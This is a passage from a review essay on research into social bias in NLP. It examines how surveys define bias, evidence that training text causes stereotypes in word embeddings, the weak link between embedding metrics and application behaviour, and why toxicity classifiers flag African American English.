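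Of the 155 papers Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 61 give examples of bias instead of defining it. The other 94 evaluate or define bias purely mathematically, for instance as the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of search results. Ghosh and Wilson do not accept a formula as a definition. Bhandari is much more lenient. His example of a well-defined bias is a passage in which researchers say they will compare a language model's scores for 100 British and 100 Indian job interviews. This describes an experiment but leaves open what would make the scores biased.

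Gender bias appears in 151 of Ghosh and Wilson's 189 papers, or 80%, but only 58 papers study only gender bias. Race or ethnicity appears in 57, age in 39, religion in 36 and nationality in 25. Devinney (2025), in *Power(ful) Associations*, cites Gupta and colleagues for the claim that nearly half of the past decade's papers on bias in NLP focus on binary gender. These figures could all be correct, since a paper that tests for gender, race and age bias counts towards the 80% but perhaps not towards the "nearly half".

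Some researchers explained why they chose to study gender. The most common reason was convenience, since large datasets with gender labels already exist. This is a social explanation of the research rather than of any system's behaviour. The supply of labelled data influences which groups researchers study, and groups without it, such as oppressed castes in India, get less attention.

Ghosh and Wilson also found that only 20 papers, about 11%, explain how developers or users can apply the findings to real systems. They did not count releasing code, which they regard as serving academic transparency. So even researchers who propose technical remedies seldom describe how to use them. Ghosh and Wilson acknowledge that conferences limit paper length and that companies may have adopted some of the methods without any paper recording it.

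Their sample is weaker outside NLP. The search returned 3,980 results for the AI conference NeurIPS and 3,350 for AAAI, but they screened only the first 250 from each, so Google Scholar's ranking determined which 6% or 7% of the results they saw. They screened every match from the ACL Anthology, so the findings are more reliable for NLP than for AI research as a whole.

### What a topic model can count

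Jarrahi and colleagues have by far the largest collection, with 6,520 articles published since 2000, but their results are the least relevant to the question of blame. They searched for "bias" together with terms from AI and ran a topic model on the abstracts. The model treats each abstract as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. It produced 39 topics. They discarded 15 that changed when they reran the model and six that made little sense or had little to do with bias, which left 18.

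Every article in the collection matched the word "bias", in any sense. One topic concerns the numbers called biases that are adjusted when a neural network is trained. Another concerns the "bias field", a smooth distortion in images from magnetic resonance scanners, and a third covers search algorithms that favour promising directions. None of these topics concerns social groups. If they take up much of the collection, we can learn from it how engineers use the word, but not whether people who study discrimination blame the data, the model or society.

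Restricting the collection to articles on discrimination would not solve the problem, because this kind of topic model ignores word order. It represents "biased data lead to discrimination" and "discrimination leads to biased data" almost identically, although the second reverses the cause and effect of the first.

Jarrahi and colleagues relied on their own judgement to link topics to conceptions of bias. They grouped the 18 topics into four themes, and assigned two themes to a technical conception of bias and two to a sociotechnical one, in which bias arises from the interplay of technology and its social context. They classed the "data bias" theme as sociotechnical, although it includes the search algorithms and a problem that slows the training of image-recognition networks. They classed NLP as technical, although they describe its main concern as social inequality reflected in text. They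 concede that the division is not rigid and that some topics reflect patterns in the collection other than ideas about bias.

Their statement that NLP researchers attribute bias to training data also rests on less evidence than the size of the collection suggests. The coders interpreted each topic from its most typical words and its twenty most relevant papers. The paper they list as most representative of NLP is a study of gender stereotypes in 1.8 billion words of fiction from an online writing community. Blodgett and colleagues excluded work of that kind, which examines what people write rather than how a system treats them.

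### Agreement between the reviews, and change after 2020

Apart from the topic model, the reviewers agree that authors often fail to say what they mean by bias or why it is wrong. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that publications often work with narrow definitions and ignore parallel research. But the reviews are not independent, and some of the agreement comes from overlap in the papers and reviewers. Devinney and colleagues took 115 of their first 126 papers from the list Blodgett and colleagues had compiled, and Su Lin Blodgett was also one of the four people who wrote the survey on race.

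Devinney and colleagues provide the best evidence on change over time, because they applied one set of labels to two groups of papers. They collected the first group in mid-2020, and the second is a random sample of papers from 2020 and 2021.

| | First group (126 papers) | Second group (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Does not explicitly define gender, though the methods imply a definition | 49% | 48% |
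| Treats gender as two categories | 94% | 82% |
| Addresses stereotyping | 4% | 30% |
| Covers a language other than English | 17% | 42% |

Authors were no more likely to define gender than before, but fewer assumed that there are only two genders. With fifty papers in the second group, the true share making this assumption could be anywhere between about 69% and 90%, so the fall from 94% is probably not due to chance alone. The way Devinney and colleagues found the papers may still explain part of the fall, since the first group came from existing bibliographies and the second from a keyword search. Nine papers in the second group accounted for more than two genders at least in theory, but more than half of these had trouble doing so in practice, for example because the data included too few nonbinary people.

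Later reviews suggest that practice still lags behind. In Ghosh and Wilson's collection, 138 of the 151 papers on gender consider only two genders, and 114 of those 138 mention this as a limitation. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) identifies relatively few papers that go beyond the everyday understanding of gender. Most of these deal with bias against LGBTQIA+ people, which researchers tend to treat as a separate subject.

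The 2020 survey found that 32% of papers had no apparent ethical concerns, and somewhat less than a third of the Amsterdam sample used no ethical terms. These are the most comparable figures on moral reasoning, but the match is rough because the coding differed. They show no sign of a large improvement by 2022.

Ghosh and Wilson argue that researchers have not heeded the call for definitions, but their figures conflict. According to the abstract, 94 of the 155 papers without a definition appeared in the past five years, while the introduction gives 74 of 136. In the findings, 94 is the number of papers with a purely mathematical treatment, which fits the total. The figure in the abstract may therefore be a mistake.

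Even if the figure is correct, it means little without the total number of papers from those years. If 126 of the 189 papers were recent, 75% of the recent papers would lack a definition, compared with 97% of the older ones, and the field would have improved considerably. If only 105 were recent, the shares would be 90% of the recent papers and 73% of the older ones, and the field would have got worse.

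The 2020 survey had over 1,400 citations by the time Ghosh and Wilson wrote, and the papers in their collection mostly cite it for the definitions of allocational and representational harm. Ghosh and Wilson found three papers that define bias and refer to the survey's advice to do so. The advice has at least reached some classrooms. *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (Gautam, 2025) describes a university seminar in which students read a critique of a concept such as "bias" and then use it to examine three recent papers.

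## Word embeddings and the text they were trained on

The reviewers' count of how often researchers blame the training text does not establish whether those researchers are right. Others have tested the explanation for word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In 2016 and 2017, two groups found stereotypes in embeddings and attributed them to the training text, and much of the later work on bias in NLP followed their pattern. Other researchers then deleted documents from the training text, compared embeddings with census data, and examined embeddings altered to remove the stereotypes. Their results mostly supported the explanation for the embeddings themselves, but it turned out to be a poor guide to bias in the applications where people expected the harm.

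### How text becomes a vector

An embedding algorithm reads a large body of text, or corpus, and records which words appear near which others. One popular method, GloVe, counts how often word *j* occurs near word *i* and stores the count as $X_{ij}$. It then gives every word a vector $w_i$ and every neighbouring word a vector $u_j$, and adjusts the numbers until

$$w_i \cdot u_j + b_i + c_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

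for as many pairs as possible, with more weight on common pairs. (The constants $b_i$ and $c_j$ are "biases" only in the engineers' sense.) Another popular method, word2vec, trains a small neural network to predict words from their neighbours or the reverse. Either way, each word ends up with one fixed vector, typically of about 300 numbers, and words that keep similar company get similar vectors.

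To compare two words, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The dot product $u \cdot v$ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If all vectors have length 1, the cosine equals the dot product.

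Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The difference between "man" and "woman" resembles the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can compute king − man + woman and look for the nearest word. This method made embeddings famous and also drew attention to their stereotypes.

### The gender direction and its removal

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a widely used word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles. They found that the vector arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen" also led from "computer programmer" to "homemaker". They remark that one might have hoped for little gender bias in the embedding because many of the articles' writers were professional journalists.

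They looked for a single direction in the space that captures gender. They took ten pairs, such as she/he, woman/man and mother/father, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and calculated the direction $g$ that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences. For a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral, they defined

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w,g)|^c$$

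where $c$ sets how strictly to count small deviations. With $c = 1$, the 327 occupation words they tested scored 0.08.

The repair subtracts the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along $g$ and stretches what remains back to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w - (w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

Suppose there are only three dimensions, and the first of them is the gender direction, so $g = (1, 0, 0)$.

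| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.60, 0.80) |

The gender component of "nurse" falls from 0.60 to zero, and the word's cosine with "receptionist" falls from 0.74 to 0.60. By this calculation, about a fifth of the two words' similarity came from gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues intended the rest to remain because the words may have other things in common.

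A second step, which they call equalising, makes the words in each gendered pair differ only along $g$. Without it, "nurse" could still be closer to "she" than to "he" because the pronouns also differ in other ways. To decide which words to leave alone, Bolukbasi and colleagues used a dictionary to help choose 218 words that are gendered by definition, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. They acknowledge that the choice is subjective.

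To test the repair, they had a program generate 150 she/he analogies and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each one. The share of analogies in which at least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype fell from 19% before the repair to 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

### An association test borrowed from psychology

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) tested for a wider range of stereotypes. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair concepts. For example, people who associate flowers with pleasantness sort items faster when flowers and pleasant words share a response key. The version for embeddings replaces reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors.

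The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, uses two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (say, science and arts words), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (say, male and female words). The association of one word $w$ is the difference between its average similarities:

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size compares the two target sets:

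$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

The effect size is zero if science and arts words lean equally towards the male words, and it cannot exceed 2. Researchers calculate a p-value by randomly reshuffling the target words between the two sets and counting how often the difference is at least as large.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to a ready-made GloVe embedding of 840 billion words and word fragments from the web. They found every association that they looked for, including these:

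| First pairing against second | People, *d* | Embedding, *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and pleasant; insects and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names and pleasant; African American names and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names and career; female names and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths and male; arts and female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science and male; arts and female | 1.47 | 1.24 |

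Caliskan and colleagues stress that the two columns are not on the same scale, because the "subjects" in the second are words, not people. A score of 1.81 therefore does not mean that an embedding is two and a half times as sexist as the public.

They also compared the gender association of fifty occupation words with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. An embedding trained only on text thus contained a good deal of information about the share of women in these occupations.

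### One explanation, several remedies

Both groups explained the bias the same way. People hold stereotypes, their writing contains them, and an algorithm that learns meaning from context learns the stereotypes too. In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, this is a societal rather than a statistical bias in the data, so collecting more text of the same kind will not help.

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted engineers to repair the word embeddings. They answered the objection that one should "debias society rather than word embeddings" by saying that repaired embeddings might help in a small way and that machine learning should at least not make matters worse. They conceded that some applications could make good use of the gender statistics, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

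Caliskan and colleagues preferred to leave the vectors as they were. In an August 2016 draft of their paper, they described debiasing as "fairness through blindness" and doubted it because stereotypes are part of what words mean in use, ideas about what counts as prejudice change, and the same association can be harmful in one task and necessary in another. A program that judges job applicants should not use the link between occupations and gender, but a historian who wants to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work needs it. In the published paper, they recommended specifying acceptable behaviour explicitly, for instance with mathematical fairness rules for decisions. Narayanan told Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that developers should "treat biases as part of the language". In the draft, they also suggested choosing training texts with as little prejudice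 as possible.

Researchers who agreed on the cause of the bias proposed intervening in the vectors, in the decisions made with them, or in the choice of training text. All three are engineering tasks, even though the researchers' explanation of the bias begins with society.

The published paper also used the finding to explain human prejudice. It argues that anyone offering an institutional explanation of a prejudiced decision must first show that the decision was not just an unthinking reproduction of patterns absorbed with language. One of its examples is a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés and found that applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. The same names were also more strongly associated with pleasant words in the embedding. But this match has several possible explanations, and it is unclear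 why the institutional one should carry the burden of proof. Recruiters may have absorbed the association from language, or writers and recruiters may both have acquired it from a segregated society.

### Deleting documents

The most direct way to test whether text causes the bias is to change the text. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, did this with a simplified Wikipedia and with *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They wanted to know how much each document $p$ contributes to a bias score $B$:

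$$\Delta_p B = B(w) - B(\tilde{w})$$

Here $w$ is the embedding of the full corpus and $\tilde{w}$ is the embedding of the corpus without $p$. Retraining an embedding for every newspaper article is impractical, so they estimated the effect of removing each one. They subtracted the article's word counts from the total and approximated how the vectors in the test would shift. They then checked the estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining. The predictions closely matched the results, with an $r^2$ of at least 0.985 in every configuration.

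In the *Times* embedding, the science/arts test gave an effect size of 1.14. The articles that raised it most were mainly about the work of male scientists and engineers, including several obituaries and a report headed "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences". One of the articles that lowered it most was about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy. Brunet and colleagues then trained word2vec without the 10,000 articles that contributed most, less than 1% of the corpus, and its effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11. Removing random sets of articles produced a significant change in only 2 of 36 cases, about as many as expected by chance.

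This is strong evidence that the text causes the measured association, because the researchers changed the text rather than just observing a correlation. But the experiment also exposed a weakness in the measurement. Removing 0.07% of the articles was enough to reverse the GloVe score, though such a small change could not have reversed the newspaper's overall portrayal of women in science. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. Rare words have unstable vectors, and the test averages over short lists, so a few articles can change the score substantially. A score of 1.14 therefore describes those particular words in those particular articles more reliably than it describes the culture that produced them.

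Removing bias by changing the text is also harder than the deletions suggest. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) describes randomly swapping common gendered words, such as "he" and "she", before training. Some bias remained, partly because people's names carry gender too. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, found that the choice of embedding algorithm can also strengthen or weaken a bias. They also found that user-generated content may be less biased than encyclopedic text, so a corpus's reputation may be a poor guide to how biased it is.

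### A century of text and census data

In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) treated bias in embeddings as a measurement of society instead of a fault. If embeddings reflect society, historians can use them to study it.

Garg and colleagues used a separate embedding for each decade of the twentieth century, built from historical American texts and Google Books. They scored words such as "engineer" by comparing each word's distance from the average of a list of male words with its distance from the average of a list of female words. They then compared the scores with the proportion of women in each occupation in the US census. The scores and proportions were significantly correlated in every decade from 1910 to 1990, and a given score corresponded to roughly the same proportion in each decade. Both moved towards equality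 from the 1950s on.

The embeddings also reflected changes that censuses do not measure. Associations between gender and adjectives shifted sharply between the 1960s and 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words about intelligence became more closely associated with women, while words about appearance showed no significant trend. In 1910 the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous", and by 1990 they included "passive" and "sensitive". Garg and colleagues left out Black Americans because their method identified groups by surname, and the surname lists for Black and White Americans were almost the same.

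Garg and colleagues compared bias in the Google News embedding with the actual share of women in each occupation and with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female the occupation was. Each measure predicted the bias on its own, but when they put both into one regression, only the stereotype ratings remained significant. The text seems to reflect what people think about occupations more closely than who works in them.

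This complicates the claim that embeddings are an accurate mirror. Caliskan and colleagues' correlation of 0.90 means that women's share of employment accounts for about 81% of the variation in the association scores, whereas Garg and colleagues report 46% for Google News. The two studies used different texts, occupations and formulas, so the gap may have several causes. Still, the lower figure leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and some of it could come from stereotypes that exaggerate real differences. Garg and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and do not claim to have established how any stereotype arose.

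### Why the program never answered "doctor"

Part of the famous effect came from the analogy programs rather than from text or society. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual programs cannot return any of the words in the question. If the question is "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the program must return a word other than "doctor", even if the embedding is unbiased. They removed this rule and reran the standard method on the Google News embedding.

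| Question | Answer with the rule | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

Mikolov and colleagues, who introduced the analogy task, had a reason for the rule. Without it, accuracy on their standard test questions falls from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program repeats an input word, giving answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king". A program that usually repeats its input would also answer "doctor" for a biased embedding. The new answers in the right-hand column therefore show that the old ones were poor evidence of bias, but they don't show that the embedding is unbiased.

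Bolukbasi and colleagues had stated the restriction in an appendix. Their analogy generator uses a different formula, but it also scores any pair of identical words as zero, so it could not have produced "she is to doctor as he is to doctor". The drop from 19% to 6% is therefore a difference between two lists that both lacked the most neutral answers.

Researchers' expectations also affected which analogies they reported. In the first version of another well-known paper, Manzini and colleagues reported that *black* is to *criminal* as *caucasian* is to *police*. They had accidentally reversed the query, and the actual result was that *caucasian* is to *criminal* as *black* is to *police*. They had looked through the top answers for a biased one and found one even with the query reversed. They corrected the mistake in later versions.

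Nissim and colleagues insist that embeddings do contain human biases. Their criticism of analogies does not apply to the association test or the comparison with the census, because neither requires a program to choose an answer.

### What survived the repair

Bolukbasi and colleagues defined bias as closeness to the gender direction, removed that direction, and found that the bias was gone by that measure. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested what remained. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two groups by their debiased vectors. The groups matched the original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words, and it still predicted the original leaning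 of 89% of 4,000 others.

They repeated the tests on an embedding by Zhao and colleagues, who had changed the training so that most gender information would collect in one number that users could then discard. On this embedding, the sorting was 85.6% accurate and the classifier was 96.5% accurate.

The toy example shows why this happens. "Nurse" and "receptionist" were still fairly similar after the repair, even though their gender components were unrealistically large. In the Google News embedding, an occupation word has an average cosine of 0.08 to the gender direction, and a word with that cosine has less than 1% of its squared length along that direction. Removing so little can hardly change which words are neighbours. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

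Gonen and Goldberg conclude that such methods mostly hide the bias. Their criticism of the definition is convincing, though they somewhat overstate the case with the sorting experiment. The male-leaning words included "rookie", "training camp" and "teammates", and the female-leaning ones "bra", "diets" and "watercolors". An algorithm could separate many of these by topic, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had deliberately kept topical similarities. They had also named the problem of "indirect bias" themselves, and could offer only examples as evidence that their repair reduced it. Gender and topic are entangled in the text, so no one can remove all traces of gender without damaging the information about topic. In this respect the failure of the repair supports the original explanation, because the stereotypes are spread across the whole pattern of word use and not confined to a single direction.

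### From vectors to applications

All these measurements concern vectors, which affect people, for example in hiring, only through the applications that use them. Bolukbasi and colleagues motivated their work with an imagined search engine that ranks a computer science student called John above one called Mary. The explanation covers such cases only if bias in the vectors leads to bias in the application.

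*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, tested whether bias measured in an embedding predicts bias in applications built on it. The paper compared WEAT, an *intrinsic* measure that examines the embedding itself, with two *extrinsic* measures, which examine what a finished application does. Equality of opportunity requires the system to recognise true cases equally often in each group, and predictive parity requires its positive answers to be equally reliable for each group. Across several tasks and languages, higher WEAT scores went with more unequal treatment only in very restricted settings. Often there was no relationship, and sometimes there was a negative one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to judge models, but still consider it a good tool for describing human texts.

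The two kinds of test may have measured different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests. Correlations rose to moderate or high in coreference resolution, but there was still little or no correlation in hate speech detection. Even in coreference resolution, where the two measures agreed best, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of around 0.1 in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. A WEAT score of zero therefore does not guarantee that an application using the embedding will be unbiased.

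*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence in later language models. An intrinsic measure correlated strongly with behaviour when both used the same dataset, but practically not at all ($r^2 = 0.025$) when the measure used a different one.

In the 2016 draft, Caliskan and colleagues report that the gender associations of fifty occupation words almost perfectly predicted whether Google Translate would render a gender-neutral Turkish pronoun as "he" or "she". They took the associations from a public embedding, and nothing in the draft suggests that Google's system used it. More likely, the embedding and Google's system had learned the same pattern from similar text. If so, the text may well explain the translations, but repairing the embedding would not have changed them.

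Brunet and colleagues deleted documents from the training text and showed that the text shapes the vectors. The most important gap in the original explanation is the step from vectors to unequal treatment, which also depends on the task, the other training data and how developers use the vectors.

### After static embeddings

NLP researchers have largely moved on from these static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. From about 2018, models such as BERT computed each word's vector from its context, so "nurse" as a job and "nurse" as a verb no longer shared one. Today's large language models do the same on a far larger scale and can also write, so researchers can test their behavior by prompting them instead of inspecting their vectors.

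*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes how bias measurements changed along with the models. Researchers first adapted WEAT to whole sentences, then built benchmarks such as CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which check whether a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to a less stereotypical one. As with word embeddings, different measures disagreed, and a score could improve without changing the model's behaviour in applications. The paper also reports that researchers increasingly treat "bias" as a family of measurements that depend on context. As its title suggests, an association in a current model may not show up in the model's decisions.

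Researchers still commonly infer from biased output that the training text was biased, as in several of the 2025 papers in Bhandari's review. Ananthram and colleagues compared models with different pretraining, which is closer to Brunet and colleagues' deletions than to simply assuming the cause. But modern chat models also go through post-training, which GloVe and word2vec did not, so evidence about static embeddings cannot settle where a chat model's biases come from.

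Social scientists still use static embeddings because they take bias in the embeddings as evidence of bias in the training text. *Sexist textbooks* uses word2vec alongside simple word counts to measure gender bias in 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applies the association test to Wikipedia in 82 languages and to web text in 75, and reports stronger stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. The scores' failure to predict what an application will do does not matter for this purpose, but their sensitivity to rare words does, because a translated list may contain everyday words in one language and rare ones in another.

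## Toxicity detection and African American English

Toxicity classifiers score posts for how rude or abusive they seem. They can affect people more directly than associations in word embeddings do, because platforms use the scores to hide posts, remove them or send them to moderators. In 2019, researchers reported that these classifiers flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than harmless posts in other varieties of English. They and others have since attributed these false alarms to the data, the annotators, the annotators' beliefs, the instructions they were given and the way developers define the task. Several of these explanations have good evidence, and all of them could be true at once, but few of the experiments distinguish between them.

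### False alarms on identity words

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) had given an earlier explanation based on single words. They examined a classifier built at Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Alphabet, and trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier had learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse. On this account, the labels were correct but the data contained too few harmless uses of the word.

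The remedy followed from the diagnosis. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, enough to bring each word's share of toxic examples into line with the rest of the dataset. They assumed that encyclopedia text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5%. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 random passages. They then tested all versions on artificial sentences that differed only in the identity word, and added up how far each word's false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences flagged) lay from the overall rate:

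$$\sum_{t \in T} |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|$$

The sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the chosen passages and rose slightly, to 77.72, with the random ones. With 51 words, the sum for a single model cannot exceed 51, so these figures are probably totals across the ten models trained for each version. If so, the average gap per word fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. The classifier ranked ordinary comments almost exactly as well as before.

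The control distinguishes two easily confused explanations, too little data and unbalanced data, and the result supports the second. The imbalance arose because people used "gay" as an insult, so a social explanation would also have been true, but the engineers didn't need it to reduce the false alarms. They did need a list of the affected words and text they could safely assume was harmless, both of which are much harder to find for a dialect.

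### Two studies of tweets

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained classifiers on two popular collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one with about 25,000 tweets from 2017 and the other with about 100,000 from 2018. To estimate dialect, they used a model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor had built in 2016 by linking the words in tweets to census data on the places the tweets came from. "White-aligned" tweets are those whose wording resembles that of tweets from mostly white neighbourhoods.

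| Training data | False alarm | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 collection | Inoffensive tweet called "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2018 collection | Tweet wrongly called "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. The classifier trained on the 2017 collection correctly labeled 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. A false alarm rate of 46.3% on the African American English tweets is compatible with 94.3% accuracy only if the crowd workers had labeled at least 87% of those tweets offensive. Labeling one of them offensive therefore nearly always matched the workers' judgment, but the classifier still did so too often.

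The false alarms in the table are tweets that the classifier flagged but the crowd workers had not, so they can't be blamed directly on prejudiced labels. The classifier seems to have overgeneralised about a whole dialect, much as Dixon and colleagues' classifier did about the word "gay". If the labels were also too harsh, the table understates the problem, because some tweets that count as correctly flagged were harmless.

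Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets and ran it on tweets by users who wrote mostly in black-aligned or white-aligned English. In nearly every category, it flagged black-aligned tweets more often. When trained on the 2017 dataset, it classified 17% of black-aligned tweets as offensive, against 6.5% of white-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues chose a simple classifier partly because they expected any bias to be "a function of the training data itself". They varied the data but not the method, so their study could not have shown that the method mattered, as they acknowledge. Sap and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which the choice of classifier made no difference to their findings.

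Black-aligned tweets might also contain more of the words that classifiers respond to. One spelling of a racial slur, which many Black speakers use casually, was fifteen times as common in them. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets with this word, and then only tweets with a common sexist insult. Most gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the slur, the classifier trained on the 2017 collection labelled 58% of the black-aligned ones as hate speech, compared with 65% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets with the sexist insult, the rates for the classifier trained on the 2018 collection were 7.4% and 2.7%, a larger ratio than for tweets in general. Word frequency explains part of the disparity but probably not all of it. Neither study had independent judgements of which tweets in the comparison sets were abusive. Sap and colleagues state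 that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

Davidson and colleagues suspected that the bias began when researchers collected the tweets. The researchers who built the 2017 collection had searched Twitter for terms from a public list of hate speech. Some of those terms are common in African American English, so the search brought in many tweets by its speakers. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) later found that some topics in the 2018 collection were both more typical of African American English and more often labelled abusive. A classifier may therefore react partly to what people write about.

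### What happened when annotators knew the dialect

Sap and colleagues went further and ran an experiment on the labelling itself. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the likely race of the author. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

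| What the workers knew | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%. The tweets were the same in each group, so their wording alone cannot explain the differences in ratings. This finding shifted the explanation for the bias from the data to the people who label them, and it remains the clearest evidence that the labels are part of the problem.

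It is less clear why the workers' answers changed. The instructions for the second and third groups also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave examples that are harmless in African American English. A worker who answered "no" may have understood the tweet better or just followed the hint. Sap and colleagues add that the wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the answers, and that about three quarters of the workers were white. They did not train a classifier on the new ratings, so the experiment does not show how many false alarms the better-informed labels would have prevented.

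Replacing crowd workers with experts may not help much. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the five collections in Davidson and colleagues' study, and the classifier trained on it still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. But many of the tweets in that collection came from an earlier one built with the same search terms, so the search terms could have caused the bias.

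### Beliefs, instructions and language ideology

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), also with Maarten Sap as first author, used questionnaires to study why annotators disagree. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Ignorance of the dialect alone can't easily explain this pattern, since people don't need to know African American English to recognise an insult against Black people. For anti-Black language, scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's widely used toxicity tool, agreed better with the ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs. These findings are correlations, however, and people with such beliefs may differ from others in many ways.

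Other researchers object to the focus on annotators. Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2024) headed one passage of *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI* "Don't blame the data, don't blame the annotator" (reprinted in co-author Ferrara's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*). They argue that people who blame the data think they can simply remove the bias from it, and so neglect other choices in how a system is built and used. Those who blame annotators overlook whoever designed the task. They cite Parmar and colleagues' 2023 work on "instruction bias", which enters a dataset through the instructions given to annotators. They also cite Miceli and colleagues, who would rather examine annotators' working conditions, namely low pay, close surveillance and little chance to ask questions about the task.

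This is partly an argument about responsibility, and that part is persuasive. A crowd worker who gets a tweet without context, and has no way to report that it makes no sense on its own, has far less power over the result than the researcher who wrote the form. The argument is weaker as an account of causes, because annotators' beliefs can affect the labels even if somebody else deserves the blame. The passage also offers no measurement of how instructions affect the labelling of tweets in dialect. The closest evidence is Sap and colleagues' own experiment, in which the "dialect" treatment also changed the instructions. General advice seems not to be enough, since the workers who labelled the 2017 collection already had instructions to judge the whole tweet in context and not to go by particular words.

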